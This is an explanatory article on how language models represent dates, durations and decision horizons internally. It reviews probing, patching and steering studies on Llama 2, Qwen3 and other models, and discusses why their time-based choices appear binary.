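# How language models represent time internally, and why their choices about time come out binary

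## What it means for a model to represent time, and to lose it

Large language models compute what is likely to come next in a text. Some of the intermediate numbers they produce vary in an orderly way with the dates, durations and deadlines in the text. But when users ask the same models to choose between an earlier and a later benefit, the answers often jump between two extremes or follow the order in which the prompt lists the options. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, have not settled whether the graded information about time disappears before the choice, remains but does not affect it, or affects it in a way that a two-way answer cannot show.

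*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of the prompts given to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The prompt casts the model as the head of a household who must pick the best investment: a) 20,000 dollars in 6 months, or b) 500,000 dollars in 10 years. It also tells the model to choose the option with "the greatest benefit for this time horizon: 8 months". In the printed example the model chooses b), but a) is the only defensible answer, because after eight months the first investment has paid out and the second has more than nine years to go.

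This example conflicts with an appendix in which Rios-Sialer and colleagues follow one pair of prompts through the network. There, the model sees the same two options and the same 8-month line but answers a). It answers b) only when they delete the line. The conflict might come from different wording elsewhere in the prompt, random sampling of the reply, or an error in one of the two places. The example can still show what each kind of failure would look like, but the evidence that the model does go wrong on such prompts comes from a separate test. In that test, the model picked the option that could not deliver in time in 47 to 53 percent of cases at horizons of one to five years. The test did not include an 8-month horizon.

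### From the words of the prompt to a letter

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The appendix version of the example has 166 tokens, with "8" at position 103 and "months" at position 104. Each token starts as a long list of numbers, and the model passes these lists through 36 layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Each layer adds its output to the token's running activation, which is called the residual stream.

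A layer makes two additions. Attention brings in material from other positions: for each token it computes a set of weights over the tokens and adds a weighted mix of what their activations hold. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small neural network, then works on one token at a time and adds its own result. If h(L) is the residual stream of one token as it enters layer L, then

h(L+1) = h(L) + attention(L) + MLP(L).

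A layer can't delete an earlier contribution to this sum, but it can cancel it by adding its negative or outweigh it by adding something larger. Any claim that a model has "lost" a quantity must mean that something like this has happened.

Information also moves in only one direction. At each layer, the computation for a token can use only what lower layers have computed for that token and earlier ones, except that the MLP also receives what attention in its own layer has just added. Three facts about the example follow from this without an experiment. First, the two options come before the 8-month line, so the activations at "6 months" and "10 years" are the same whatever horizon follows, and the model cannot compare delay with horizon there. Second, the model cannot tell 8 months from 8 years at the token "8", only once it reaches "months". Third, the prompt asks for the choice before the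 reasons, so the reasons cannot influence which letter the model chooses.

The model must therefore turn the horizon into a choice between position 104 and the token just before the letter (the "deciding token"). That stretch includes the turn boundary, the fixed template tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. Rios-Sialer and colleagues locate the change from horizon to preference at this boundary.

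At the deciding token, the model converts the last activation into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the scores and scaling them to add up to 1 gives probabilities. In the example, the useful number is the logit difference, the score of "a" minus the score of "b". If the two letters share all the probability, a difference of d gives "a" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−d). This curve is steep near d = 0 and nearly flat at the ends, so adding 2 to a difference of −1 raises the probability of "a" from 27 to 73 percent, while adding 2 to a difference of 5 raises it only from 99.3 to 99.9 percent.

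If the model then takes the top-scoring token, it prints the same letter whether the logit difference is 0.1 or 10. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to a count of right answers. The logit difference is continuous and close to a linear function of the residual stream. The count changes only when the difference crosses zero, so it can credit the whole effect to the component that finally moved the difference across zero, even when other components contributed.

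### What "time" refers to

Studies of time in language models measure several different things. A calendar date is a position on a shared timeline. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) study such positions in *The Other Mind* by having models judge how similar two years are. Weekdays and months of the year are positions on a repeating cycle. A duration has a length but no position, since eight months is the same length whether it starts in March or October.

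Delays and horizons are both durations counted from now, but they play different roles in a decision. A delay is the time until one option pays out. The time horizon is the future moment at which the results of the decision are to be judged. The example contains two delays, one horizon and no dates. The phrases "6 months" and "8 months" look nearly identical, and a readout that recovers the length from either one may have found only a duration, not whether that duration is a delay or the horizon.

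Representing time can also mean representing an overall orientation towards the near or far future. One of the prompts that Rios-Sialer and colleagues use asks whether an organisation should focus on firefighting and troubleshooting or on building culture and capability. It contains no time words, yet one option is clearly short-term. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* examines a short-term versus long-term direction in a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Orientation has no units, so a model could represent it clearly and still be unable to tell a deadline of 8 months from one of 9 years. Evidence about orientation therefore doesn't by itself show that a model represents horizons.

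All of these are properties of the text. Temporal preference belongs to the agent that chooses: it is how much the agent's valuation of an outcome depends on when the outcome occurs. Economists measure it through intertemporal choice, a choice between options that differ in both reward and delay. In the formulation that Rios-Sialer and colleagues adopt, an option with reward r and delay t has the value

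V = λ(t) · r,

where λ is a weight that depends on the delay, and the agent takes the option with the higher value.

Without the 8-month line in the example, the formula heavily favours b). The later reward is 25 times the earlier one, so a) wins only if the weight at 10 years is less than 4 percent of the weight at 6 months. Economists usually describe human impatience with a hyperbolic curve, λ(t) = 1/(1 + kt), in which a larger k means a more impatient person. As k grows, the ratio of the weight at 6 months to the weight at 10 years approaches 20 but never exceeds it, because 10 years is 20 times as long as 6 months, so a hyperbolic discounter chooses b) no matter how impatient they are. (A constant yearly discount rate r, with λ(t) = 1/(1 + r)^t and t in years, could make a) win if r were above about 40 percent.) The 8-month line changes the result because it gives zero weight to anything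 that arrives after the horizon, including the reward in b).

The correct answer therefore changes in a single step as the horizon grows. A faultless agent answers a) for any horizon from 6 months to just under 10 years, and b) from 10 years on if it discounts hyperbolically or not at all. A sharp switch between the two answers indicates a defect only if it happens at the wrong horizon or moves with something irrelevant, such as which option comes first.

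### Three strengths of linear representation

Much of the evidence on these quantities concerns whether a model "represents them linearly", a phrase that covers claims of very different strength. All of these claims start from a direction in activation space, which is a list of weights w as long as the activation h. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry, summing the products, and adding a constant b gives one number, w·h + b.

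In the weakest sense, representing time means that the sign of that number separates two classes, such as prompts with a horizon under a year and prompts with a longer one. A stronger claim is that the number tracks a continuous value, so that w·h + b is near 8 for an 8-month horizon and near 96 for an 8-year one. The weaker claim can hold without the stronger one, because activations could form two tight clusters, short and long, with the individual horizons in no order within each. A classifier would then score perfectly, but a regression would recover almost nothing beyond which cluster a prompt belongs to.

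*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) covers both senses with one definition. A model linearly represents a target, at a given location inside it and for a given distribution of inputs, if some linear readout at that location predicts the target with an average error below a stated tolerance. The target may be a class or a number. Each of these choices can affect the result. For example, horizons in experiments can run from one second to five centuries, and a regression on the raw number of seconds would mostly fit the longest ones. The same activations might fail the test with raw seconds as the target but pass easily with the logarithm of the horizon.

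The strongest sense concerns the direction's effect on the output. Moving the activation along the direction changes the output in proportion, so two equal steps towards "longer" shift the model's choices by equal amounts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots, uses a somewhat looser version in which steering along the direction changes the expected value of a physical quantity monotonically, meaning that the change never reverses. Lee and colleagues treat claims about effects as a separate kind. A readout supports claims about how the input forms the activation, while an intervention is needed to show how the activation affects the output. Studies in this literature often don't distinguish between the two.

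Researchers also distinguish a "weak" linear representation hypothesis, that some of a network's features are linear directions, from a "strong" one, that all of them are. This distinction is separate from the strength of the claim about any one feature.

### Probes, patching and steering

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from activations. To probe for the horizon in the example, they would run the model on many prompts with different horizons, record the activation at one token and one layer, fit the probe's weights w and bias b on part of the data, and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the horizon is linearly decodable at that token and layer, but later computation in the model may not depend on it. If the probe fails, the activation might still encode the horizon along a curve that no single direction follows.

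Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another and measures how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) describes three passes: a source prompt, a target prompt, and the target prompt again with one activation copied from the source. Suppose the source has the horizon "8 months" and the target "8 decades". One word differs, and the right answer changes from a) to b). If the model answers both correctly and the copied activation moves the target run towards a), that activation was enough to produce the short-term answer in that context. Copying the other way, from "8 decades" into the "8 months" run, tests whether the activation was necessary for a). Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

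An unchanged output is harder to interpret. *PatchLens* treats it as a sign that the relevant information lay elsewhere, but Heimersheim and Nanda point to networks in which a backup component takes over when the usual one fails. Patching an activation can then leave the output unchanged even though the network normally relies on that activation. In late layers, a changed output can also mislead, because a patch of the whole residual stream carries everything that differs between the two runs, including the decision itself. Such a patch can flip the answer letter without changing the time horizon the model represents.

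A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations during generation to shift its behaviour. They replace an activation h with h + α·v and vary the multiplier α. They commonly compute v by subtracting the average activation on short-term examples from the average on long-term ones. A shift in the output shows that adding the direction can change behaviour, but not that the model uses that direction on ordinary prompts. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction computed from a finite set of contrasting examples can pick up other factors that happen to vary with the intended one. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore build their vector from examples without explicit time words, because part of the vector would otherwise encode vocabulary.

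### Four ways to lose a horizon

The change from a graded internal quantity to a two-way preference is called collapse. At least four different situations would produce the same wrong letter in the example, although the word "collapse" suggests that the graded quantity is destroyed.

The horizon may be absent at the deciding token. In that case, the activation at the earlier token "months" still carries it, but attention never brings it forward, or later additions to the residual stream cancel it. To establish this, researchers would have to show that every reasonable readout, including nonlinear ones, fails at the deciding token. The readouts would have to fail at every layer where the horizon could still affect the logits, because a horizon missing at layer 10 may still arrive at a later one.

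The time horizon may instead be present but unread, meaning that no later computation depends on it. A probe at the deciding token easily recovers 8 months. Yet when researchers change only the part of the activation that encodes the horizon, from 8 months to 8 decades, the logit difference doesn't change.

A model can also read the horizon and reduce it to a threshold. Some component compares the horizon with a cut-off, and the rest of the network uses only the result, "before" or "after". If the cut-off is 10 years, replacing 8 months with 8 years would not change the result, because both are under 10 years, but replacing 8 months with 8 decades would. A researcher who tried only the first replacement would wrongly conclude that the model had not read the horizon. A 10-year cut-off is what the prompt calls for, while a 7-month cut-off yields b) in the example. The threshold may also sit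 outside the network. If the logit difference varies smoothly with the horizon and only the selection of a letter is abrupt, the model has kept the gradation but the answer format hides it.

Finally, another cue may outweigh the horizon, because the score is roughly a sum of contributions and an irrelevant one can be larger than the correct one. Suppose the score is the logit of the short-term option minus that of the long-term option. A horizon of 8 months adds 1, a horizon of 8 decades subtracts 1, and being listed first shifts the score by 4 toward that option. With the short-term option first, the scores are +5 and +3, so the model picks it at both horizons. With the long-term option first, the scores are −3 and −5, so the model picks that one at both. Order stability, the share of choices that stay the same when the options swap places, is zero. The model's choices alone suggest that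 it ignores the horizon, but changing the horizon moves the score by 2 in either order. Averaging the scores over the two orders gives +1 for 8 months and −1 for 8 decades, which favors the right option at both horizons.

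## Reading dates and horizons from activations with linear probes

If the horizon is missing from an activation, nothing computed from that activation alone can depend on it, so the evidence starts with what a linear probe can recover. For a quantity such as a year or a number of months, the usual probe is a ridge regression. Researchers stack the activations from n texts into a table A with n rows, put the true values in a list Y and choose the weights W that minimise

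‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without the penalty, a probe with several thousand weights could fit chance patterns in the training texts. The weights that minimise the sum of the two terms can be computed directly as W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix.

The standard score on texts outside the training set is

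R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean).

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, one that does no better than guessing the mean has an R² of 0, and a worse one has a negative R². R² measures error relative to the spread of the true values, so the same R² can correspond to an error of two years or two centuries, depending on that spread.

### Years of death, release and publication

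In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) applied this probe to dates that the text doesn't state and the model has to recall. They fed names and titles to Llama 2, Meta's family of open models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and recorded the residual stream at the last token. One dataset held 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, another 31,321 songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020, and a third 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

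R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The table gives the scores at 60 percent of each model's depth, first for the linear probe and then for a nonlinear one, a neural network with 256 neurons.

| Model | Year of death | Release date | Headline date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.785 / 0.775 | 0.788 / 0.746 | 0.564 / 0.467 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.804 / 0.818 | 0.806 / 0.808 | 0.645 / 0.656 |
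| Llama 2 70B | 0.835 / 0.839 | 0.885 / 0.884 | 0.746 / 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe never beats the linear one by more than 0.014, and Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent time linearly, or at least in a linearly decodable way. But a better nonlinear probe might have scored higher. A network of that size can approximate any linear readout, so where it scores 0.467 and the linear probe scores 0.564, it has overfitted or trained badly.

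The headlines have the lowest R² but the smallest errors in years. If their dates are spread evenly over ten years, an R² of 0.564 corresponds to a typical error of about two years. In the 7B model, the probe for historical figures has a higher R² but a median error of nearly a century.

A probe can also score well on a model that has no timeline, only separate features for "Tang dynasty", "Victorian" and so on. Because the probe is trained on the true years, it can assign a date to each feature, so the timeline is in the probe's weights and not in the model. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole century of deaths, decade of releases or year of headlines out of the training data and tested the probe on the missing block. For each item, they measured the share of other items whose predicted dates were closer to its true date than its own prediction was, where chance is 0.5. In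 the 70B model, leaving out the block raised this error only from 0.115 to 0.119 for deaths, from 0.105 to 0.122 for releases and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines.

The probes were less accurate on types of item left out of their training data, such as films or books. The average error for releases rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The predicted order stayed largely right, which suggests that the errors came more from the offset between types than from the order of dates within a type.

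### How much of the date is already in the words

The words that usually appear near a person's name can indicate when that person lived, since texts about Victorian engineers mention railways and texts about Roman consuls mention legions. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how well such associations predict dates by running the same regression on static word vectors. A static vector is a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to occur near a given word, and it is the same in every sentence. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an R² of 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.78 for Llama 2 7B. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish people who share a name, reached 0.80 on the people they covered, compared with 0.82 for Llama 2 7B on the same people.

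Barenholtz adds that the model's advantage over word vectors lies mostly in placing people in the right century. Within a century, its predictions hardly follow the order of deaths: the correlation is 0.12. This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because a real but blurred timeline would produce the same number. Only a share w = 0.004 of the variance in year of death lies within centuries. If the probe's errors have nothing to do with when in the century a person died, the expected within-century correlation is

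r = √( R²w / (R²w + 1 − R²) ).

For R² = 0.78 this gives 0.12, the value Barenholtz measured. It gives 0.10 for Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, and 0.06 for GloVe word vectors, where the measured values are 0.10 and 0.05. Century labels alone would give a correlation of zero. The low correlations therefore reflect the size of the errors and don't show that the models only sort people into centuries.

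A harder held-out test distinguishes the model's activations from fixed word associations somewhat better. Gurnee and Tegmark removed one century at a time, so the probe could interpolate between the neighbouring centuries. Barenholtz left a much wider gap by splitting the figures into five equal groups by year of death and removing each in turn. The Wikipedia vectors, which had matched Llama 2 on the ordinary test, fell to an R² of −0.27, while Llama 2 7B kept 0.19. That score is poor, but the result is the clearest sign in these experiments that the model's activations order dates in a way that fixed word associations don't.

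Calendar years raise a further problem because "1987" can also be an ordinary number. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in OLMo2-7B, an open model, that encode the year the model uses to choose verb tense. Swapping in the corresponding part of the activation from another prompt changes the tense as expected. In early layers, the swap also works more than 90 percent of the time when the other prompt contains a four-digit number that isn't a date.

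### Short-term and long-term answers in two Qwen3 models

Unlike these dates, the horizon in a decision prompt is usually stated in the text. However, the probes that researchers have trained on the two Qwen3 models classify answers as short-term or long-term instead of reading a stated horizon.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues probed Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 using 300 questions from their implicit dataset, whose answers contain no time words. They joined each question once to its short-term answer and once to its long-term answer, making 600 texts. At each of the 36 layers, they trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the activation at the last token of the answer. They kept both texts from a question on the same side of the 80/20 split so that the probe could not rely on wording from the training texts.

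Accuracy was about 80 percent at layer 0, passed 95 percent around layer 17 and peaked at 99.2 percent at layer 26. The test set held 120 texts, so the peak corresponds to one error, and accuracy above 95 percent means at most five. This difference of a few texts is too small to identify layer 26 as the place where the model stores orientation.

In an earlier run, the same researchers probed the activation at the newline that ends the chat template, after the answer. That token is identical in every prompt, so any information about the answer in its activation must have arrived through attention. The best probe still reached about 93 percent.

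As a control, Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained ten more probes per layer on shuffled labels, and these scored about 50 percent at every layer. This rules out that the probes can fit any arbitrary division of the texts and carry it over to new ones. The control can't show that the property they found is time. If every short-term answer also sounds urgent, the original probes may have found urgency instead, and shuffling the labels breaks their link with both urgency and time.

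In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers. They trained probes on 400 questions whose answers contain explicit time words, averaging the activations over all tokens of each answer. The best probes correctly classified 99.0 percent of the answers to 100 new explicit questions. On 300 implicit questions, a plain logistic regression did best, with 83.5 percent. The difference between the average long-term and short-term activations, which they later used for steering, reached 77.0 percent.

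In both studies the researchers supplied the answer, so the model had not chosen anything when they recorded its activations. A successful probe shows that the model distinguishes two kinds of text, but not which kind it would choose.

### Two transfer tests that run in opposite directions

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested their probes on the explicit dataset without retraining them. Accuracy at layer 26 stayed above 95 percent, from which they conclude that the probe captures a temporal concept rather than particular vocabulary. When Mráz and Shenk went from explicit to implicit wording, accuracy fell by at least 15 points.

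The two results are compatible because explicit answers contain two cues, time phrases and framing, while implicit answers contain only framing. For example, a question about innovation in the explicit set has the answers "Products we can ship this quarter" and "Technologies that matter in 20 years". These also differ in framing, since one is about shipping and the other about what will matter. A probe trained on implicit answers has to use framing, which is also present in explicit answers. A probe trained on explicit answers can rely mostly on phrases like "this quarter" and "20 years", which the implicit set lacks.

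On this account, good transfer from implicit to explicit answers requires only that long-term framing be similar in both sets, not that they share a representation of how far away something is. Transfer accuracy in the 4B model supports this more modest reading because it closely follows ordinary test accuracy at every layer, including the earliest ones, where the model has barely begun to combine words.

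The studies are hard to compare directly because they also differ in model size, in the layers they sampled and in whether the probe used one token or an average over many. The drop in the 32B model may also come partly from a misplaced threshold. A classifier can rank every long-term answer above its short-term partner and still mislabel many of them if all the scores on the new dataset shift the same way. Training a probe on each dataset and testing it on the other, using the same model and scoring the ranking within each question, would settle both points.

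### Urgency, abstraction and strategic vocabulary

One of the implicit questions for Qwen3-32B begins "When the system fails, the first priority becomes". The short-term answer is "containing the spreading damage before it escalates", and the long-term answer is "redesigning the architecture to prevent recurrence". A probe that detected urgency instead of time horizon would label both correctly. To separate the two, the test set would need answers that are urgent but long-term, such as "start the forty-year reforestation today, before the last topsoil washes away", or short-term but not urgent, such as "water the plants at some point this afternoon".

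The probe may also be detecting abstraction. Mráz and Shenk note that the long-term answers in the implicit set tend to be more systemic, preventive and abstract, while the short-term ones tend to be local, reactive and operational. A probe that detected abstraction would misclassify "agree on our values before lunch", which is abstract but short-term, and "repaint the bridge in 2050", which is concrete but long-term. Mráz and Shenk suggest that their direction may capture a broader short-term or long-term style of answer, and they don't claim that it isolates time horizon.

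Strategic vocabulary is built into the 4B model's dataset, whose ten categories include tactical versus strategic, crisis versus foundation, and fix versus build. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the candidate pairs, which it and Gemini 3 Flash then scored for stray time words and for matching length, grammar, formality, hedging, specificity and sentiment. These checks remove some shortcuts but not urgency, and no check could remove strategic vocabulary from a category defined by it. Useful counterexamples would pair strategic wording with a short horizon, as in "a strategy for the last five minutes of the match", or routine wording with a long one, as in "keep paying the same gas bill until 2060". Holding out whole categories would also help, because a probe trained on fix versus build might do worse on harvest versus cultivate.

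Risk is another candidate, since distant rewards are usually less certain. Leng and Nguyen report in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* that a direction trained on risky and cautious answers also changes how steeply models discount the future.

A short-term versus long-term probe can pick up something other than time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues applied one to chains of arithmetic steps, which have no short-term or long-term content. Some chains contained a deliberate error, and the probe separated these from sound ones with 73 percent accuracy at layer 10 and 63 percent at layer 24 (chance is 50 percent). They suggest that the probe captures a broad evaluation of context that carries some information about errors.

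At layer 0, after at most one layer of computation, the probe already reaches 80 percent accuracy, which covers 30 of the 49 points between chance and the peak. Much of the contrast must therefore lie in individual words. The gain in later layers may come from deeper processing or from attention collecting the rest of the answer's words at the last token. In the historical figures data, just averaging the input vectors of all the tokens in a name, instead of using only the last one, raised R² for Llama 2 7B from 0.31 to 0.52.

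Removing the time words doesn't solve this. Barenholtz tested a similar case using stories about twelve emotions, written under an instruction never to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. Averaged static vectors still separated each emotion from the others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one.) A story about grief still contains words associated with grief even if it never uses the word "grief", and an answer about the long term probably still contains words like "redesign" and "capability" after the time words are removed.

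One way to control for such cues is to adapt a method from *Fresh in memory* (2025), which studies whether activations reveal how recently a model saw something in training. It compares probes trained on a statistically balanced subset of examples with probes trained on a random subset of the same size. Because balancing shrinks the training set, the random subset shows how much of any drop in accuracy comes from having less data. For horizons, researchers could have people rate each answer for urgency and abstraction and then balance those ratings across the two labels.

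### What would show a graded horizon

The only labels for these probes are "short" and "long", so they would establish only the weakest form of linear representation even with every confound removed. Showing that the model represents horizon length by degree would require a regression on the logarithm of the horizon. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) uses the same kind of target for ordinary numbers. The formatted prompts for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 include sixteen horizons that such a regression could use.

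A high R² on those sixteen horizons would be weak evidence on its own that a probe reads durations. The horizons use eight units, from seconds to centuries, and a predictor that ignored the number and gave each unit its average log horizon would reach an R² of 0.99, assuming each horizon occurs equally often. So a probe could score almost perfectly by reading only the unit. As with the century labels for historical figures, the remedy is to hold out a whole category, in this case a unit. If the training data contain no horizon in weeks and the probe still places "3 weeks" between "10 days" and "2 months", it can't have learned the position of "weeks" from its labels. Held-out numbers, and equivalent pairs such as "24 months" and "2 years", would test whether the probe also combines the number with the unit.

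Number and unit may remain separate inside a model. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds that models comparing two measurements rely mainly on the difference between the numbers and the difference in scale between the units. Models could also use digit count as a shortcut, because longer numbers are larger. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) finds that log magnitude explains 55 to 63 percent of the variation in distances between representations, while digit count explains 8 to 15 percent.

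Several recent studies meet part of this standard:

- *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) comes closest in method. It fits a linear probe in Mistral-7B to the logarithm of numbers written in both decimal and scientific notation, with an R² above 0.998 on synthetic text. On numbers from real scientific papers the median error is about 19 percent, against 2.3 percent on the synthetic text. These are plain numbers and not durations.
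- Li and colleagues train probes for a graded quantity that does concern time, the logarithmic distance between two years. They also fit a rival target, the number of character edits that turn one year into the other, which checks for a purely textual explanation.
- *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) regresses the calendar year from 1990 to 2024 on activations in five languages and three date formats, so it varies the wording much more than most.
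- *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) applies ridge regression to a timer that takes up to 51 values. The timer counts steps in a document, not months or years.

As of October 2026, no published probe for a horizon that governs a decision appears to combine regression on the log horizon, testing on held-out units, and comparison with a text-only baseline.

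The text-only baseline is easy to underestimate. The project page *What is temporal awareness?* describes a test of whether a model plans ahead when writing code, in which the function's name and inputs predicted the outcome as well as the model's activations did. The project now compares every probe with a series of simpler baselines. For horizons, the text-only baseline could be very strong because the target, the log of the horizon, is the sum of a term for the number and a term for the unit, as in log(8 months) = log(8) + log(1 month). A linear readout of averaged word vectors can compute such a sum.

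To beat that baseline, a test needs prompts with the same words but different horizons. For example, one prompt could offer a reward in 6 months and set a horizon of 8 months, and its partner could offer the reward in 8 months and set a horizon of 6 months. The averaged word vectors are identical for the two prompts, so a probe that recovers 8 months from the first and 6 months from the second must use word order, or something the model has computed from word order about which duration is the deadline.

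## The shape of the representation: lines, logarithms, circles and curves

A linear probe that distinguished deadlines from delays would still not show how the model arranges time horizons in activation space, because it reads only one direction. Activations for horizons from "1 month" to "10 years" could advance steadily along that direction while curving through the rest of the space. A representation manifold is the line, circle or curved surface that activations trace as a quantity varies. Its shape affects what later layers can compute from the quantity in one linear step, and gaps in it could make the model's answers change abruptly for reasons that arise before the model compares any options.

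### A straight readout of a curved path

Take a value θ that runs evenly from −a to a along an arc of a circle with radius 1, and suppose the activations hold its two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ. A linear regression has to recover θ from these two numbers. The cosine is the same for θ and −θ, so it doesn't help, and the best readout is a multiple of sin θ. Its R² is the squared correlation between θ and sin θ:

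R² = 3(sin a − a cos a)² / [a⁴ · (1/2 − sin 2a / (4a))].

| Part of the circle | a | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter | π/4 | 0.999 |
| Half | π/2 | 0.986 |
| Three quarters | 3π/4 | 0.904 |
| Whole | π | 0.608 |

A path along half a circle ends in the opposite direction from its start, yet a linear fit that predicts position along the path misses only 1.4 percent of the variance. The regressions on dates in Llama 2 reached an R² of at most 0.885, leaving at least 11.5 percent of the variance unexplained, so curvature of this size would be too small to distinguish from their other error.

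The errors follow a pattern that you can't see from R². If the half circle represents the twentieth century, the fitted readout stretches the middle decade to 12.7 years and squeezes the last one into 2.0. A plot of predicted against true dates would be S-shaped.

A perfect linear fit is also possible on a curved path. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, describe an arc of this kind. A simple version is

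φ(z) = √(1 − z²) · v₀ + z · v₁,

where v₀ and v₁ are perpendicular directions of length 1. As z goes from 0 to 1, the activation φ(z) travels a quarter of a circle, and projecting it onto v₁ returns exactly z. The fit is perfect because equal steps in z are equal steps along v₁, although they are unequal steps along the arc.

### Why a network might bend a line

Modell and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions let later layers compute more functions of the horizon. These layers work largely by taking linear readouts of an activation. If horizons lie on a straight line, every linear readout rises or falls steadily with the horizon, so none can respond most strongly to horizons near 8 months. If the activation also has a coordinate for the square of the horizon z, a linear readout can compute 2cz − z², which equals c² − (z − c)² and so peaks at z = c. In their construction, a path that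 winds through p + 2 dimensions lets linear readouts compute any polynomial of degree p.

They also ask what distance means on a bent path. Their theory treats a quantity as a set of values with a distance d between them, and it rests on two assumptions. The first is that values and points on the manifold match one to one, and continuously. The second concerns cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two activations: for nearby values it depends only on their distance, as g(d²), where g falls from 1 as the distance grows. If all activations have length 1, the squared straight-line distance between two of them is 2 − 2g(d²), which for small d is about −2g′(0) · d². Each small step in value becomes a step √(−2g′(0)) times as long in activation space, and adding up small steps gives the main result:

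L(γ) = √(−2g′(0)) · L(η).

Here η is a path through the values, γ is the matching path through the activations, and L is the length of a path.

If the twelve months lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, each month spans 30 degrees, an arc of length π/6, or about 0.52. The path along the circle from January to July is 6 × π/6 = π, or about 3.14, but the straight line between them is only 2. Such a representation is locally linear in the sense that the curve is almost straight between neighbouring months, so straight-line distance is reliable only there. Longer distances have to be measured along the curve.

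Modell and colleagues took the activations of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, for the years 1900 to 1999 and ordered them by their position along the curve. The rank correlation with the true order was above 0.99. This supports a continuous timeline in the right order, but rank correlation doesn't measure spacing. It would be just as high if the curve gave the 1990s ten times as much room as the 1900s. The second assumption requires one scale for the whole curve, so whether it holds depends on the choice of d. A model that compresses distant years would violate it if d is measured in years, but might satisfy it if d is measured on a logarithmic scale.

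### Circles for weekdays and months

The best-known curved representations of time are circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found them with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar directions and examined the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. In both GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the seven weekdays formed a ring in one group and the twelve months formed a ring in another. Modell and colleagues point out that these rings also rise and fall along a third dimension, which two-dimensional plots hide.

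To test whether the circle affects answers, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They trained a probe to map the activation at the weekday to a point on a circle, with 360/7 degrees per day. They replaced that point with the one for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this moved the logits towards the answer for the new day almost as much as patching the whole layer did. When they tried points throughout the circle's plane, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

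The rest of the activation was only an average, so the circle alone must have carried enough information about the day to change the answer. The experiment doesn't show that the model calculates by rotating the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama represents cyclic concepts as circles but solves the sums with ordinary base-10 addition. GPT-2 has both circles but gets only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions right, about what guessing would give.

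### Comparing candidate shapes

A circle suits months of the year because December leads back to January, but it would suit durations poorly because it would put "12 months" next to "1 month". *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to compare candidate shapes on the same activations.

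The researcher first writes down how far apart each pair of values y should be if a given shape were right. For a line this is |yᵢ − yⱼ|, and for a logarithmic line |log yᵢ − log yⱼ|. For a circle it is the straight-line distance between two points on the rim, and for clusters it is 1 between any two different categories. The method then looks for a linear projection of the activations into three dimensions that reproduces these distances, and scores it on activations that it didn't use for fitting:

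S = Σ (projected distance − ideal distance)² / Σ (ideal distance)².

Tiblias and colleagues compared how well seven shapes fit the internal representations of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They used prompts about three people, such as who took a bus first, and measured fit with a score called stress, where lower is better. Calendar dates fitted a circle best, while durations from one day to four years fitted a logarithmic line.

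The shape also changed with the question. When the prompt asked who was born in a particular season, the same calendar dates formed separate clusters at the last token instead of a circle. A model can therefore turn a graded quantity into groups while it works out an answer, and those groups may be what the question requires. The circle is harder to explain this way, because it puts 1 January and 31 December side by side, even though they are the two dates farthest apart when the question is who took a bus first. The circle may instead come from how people write about dates in general.

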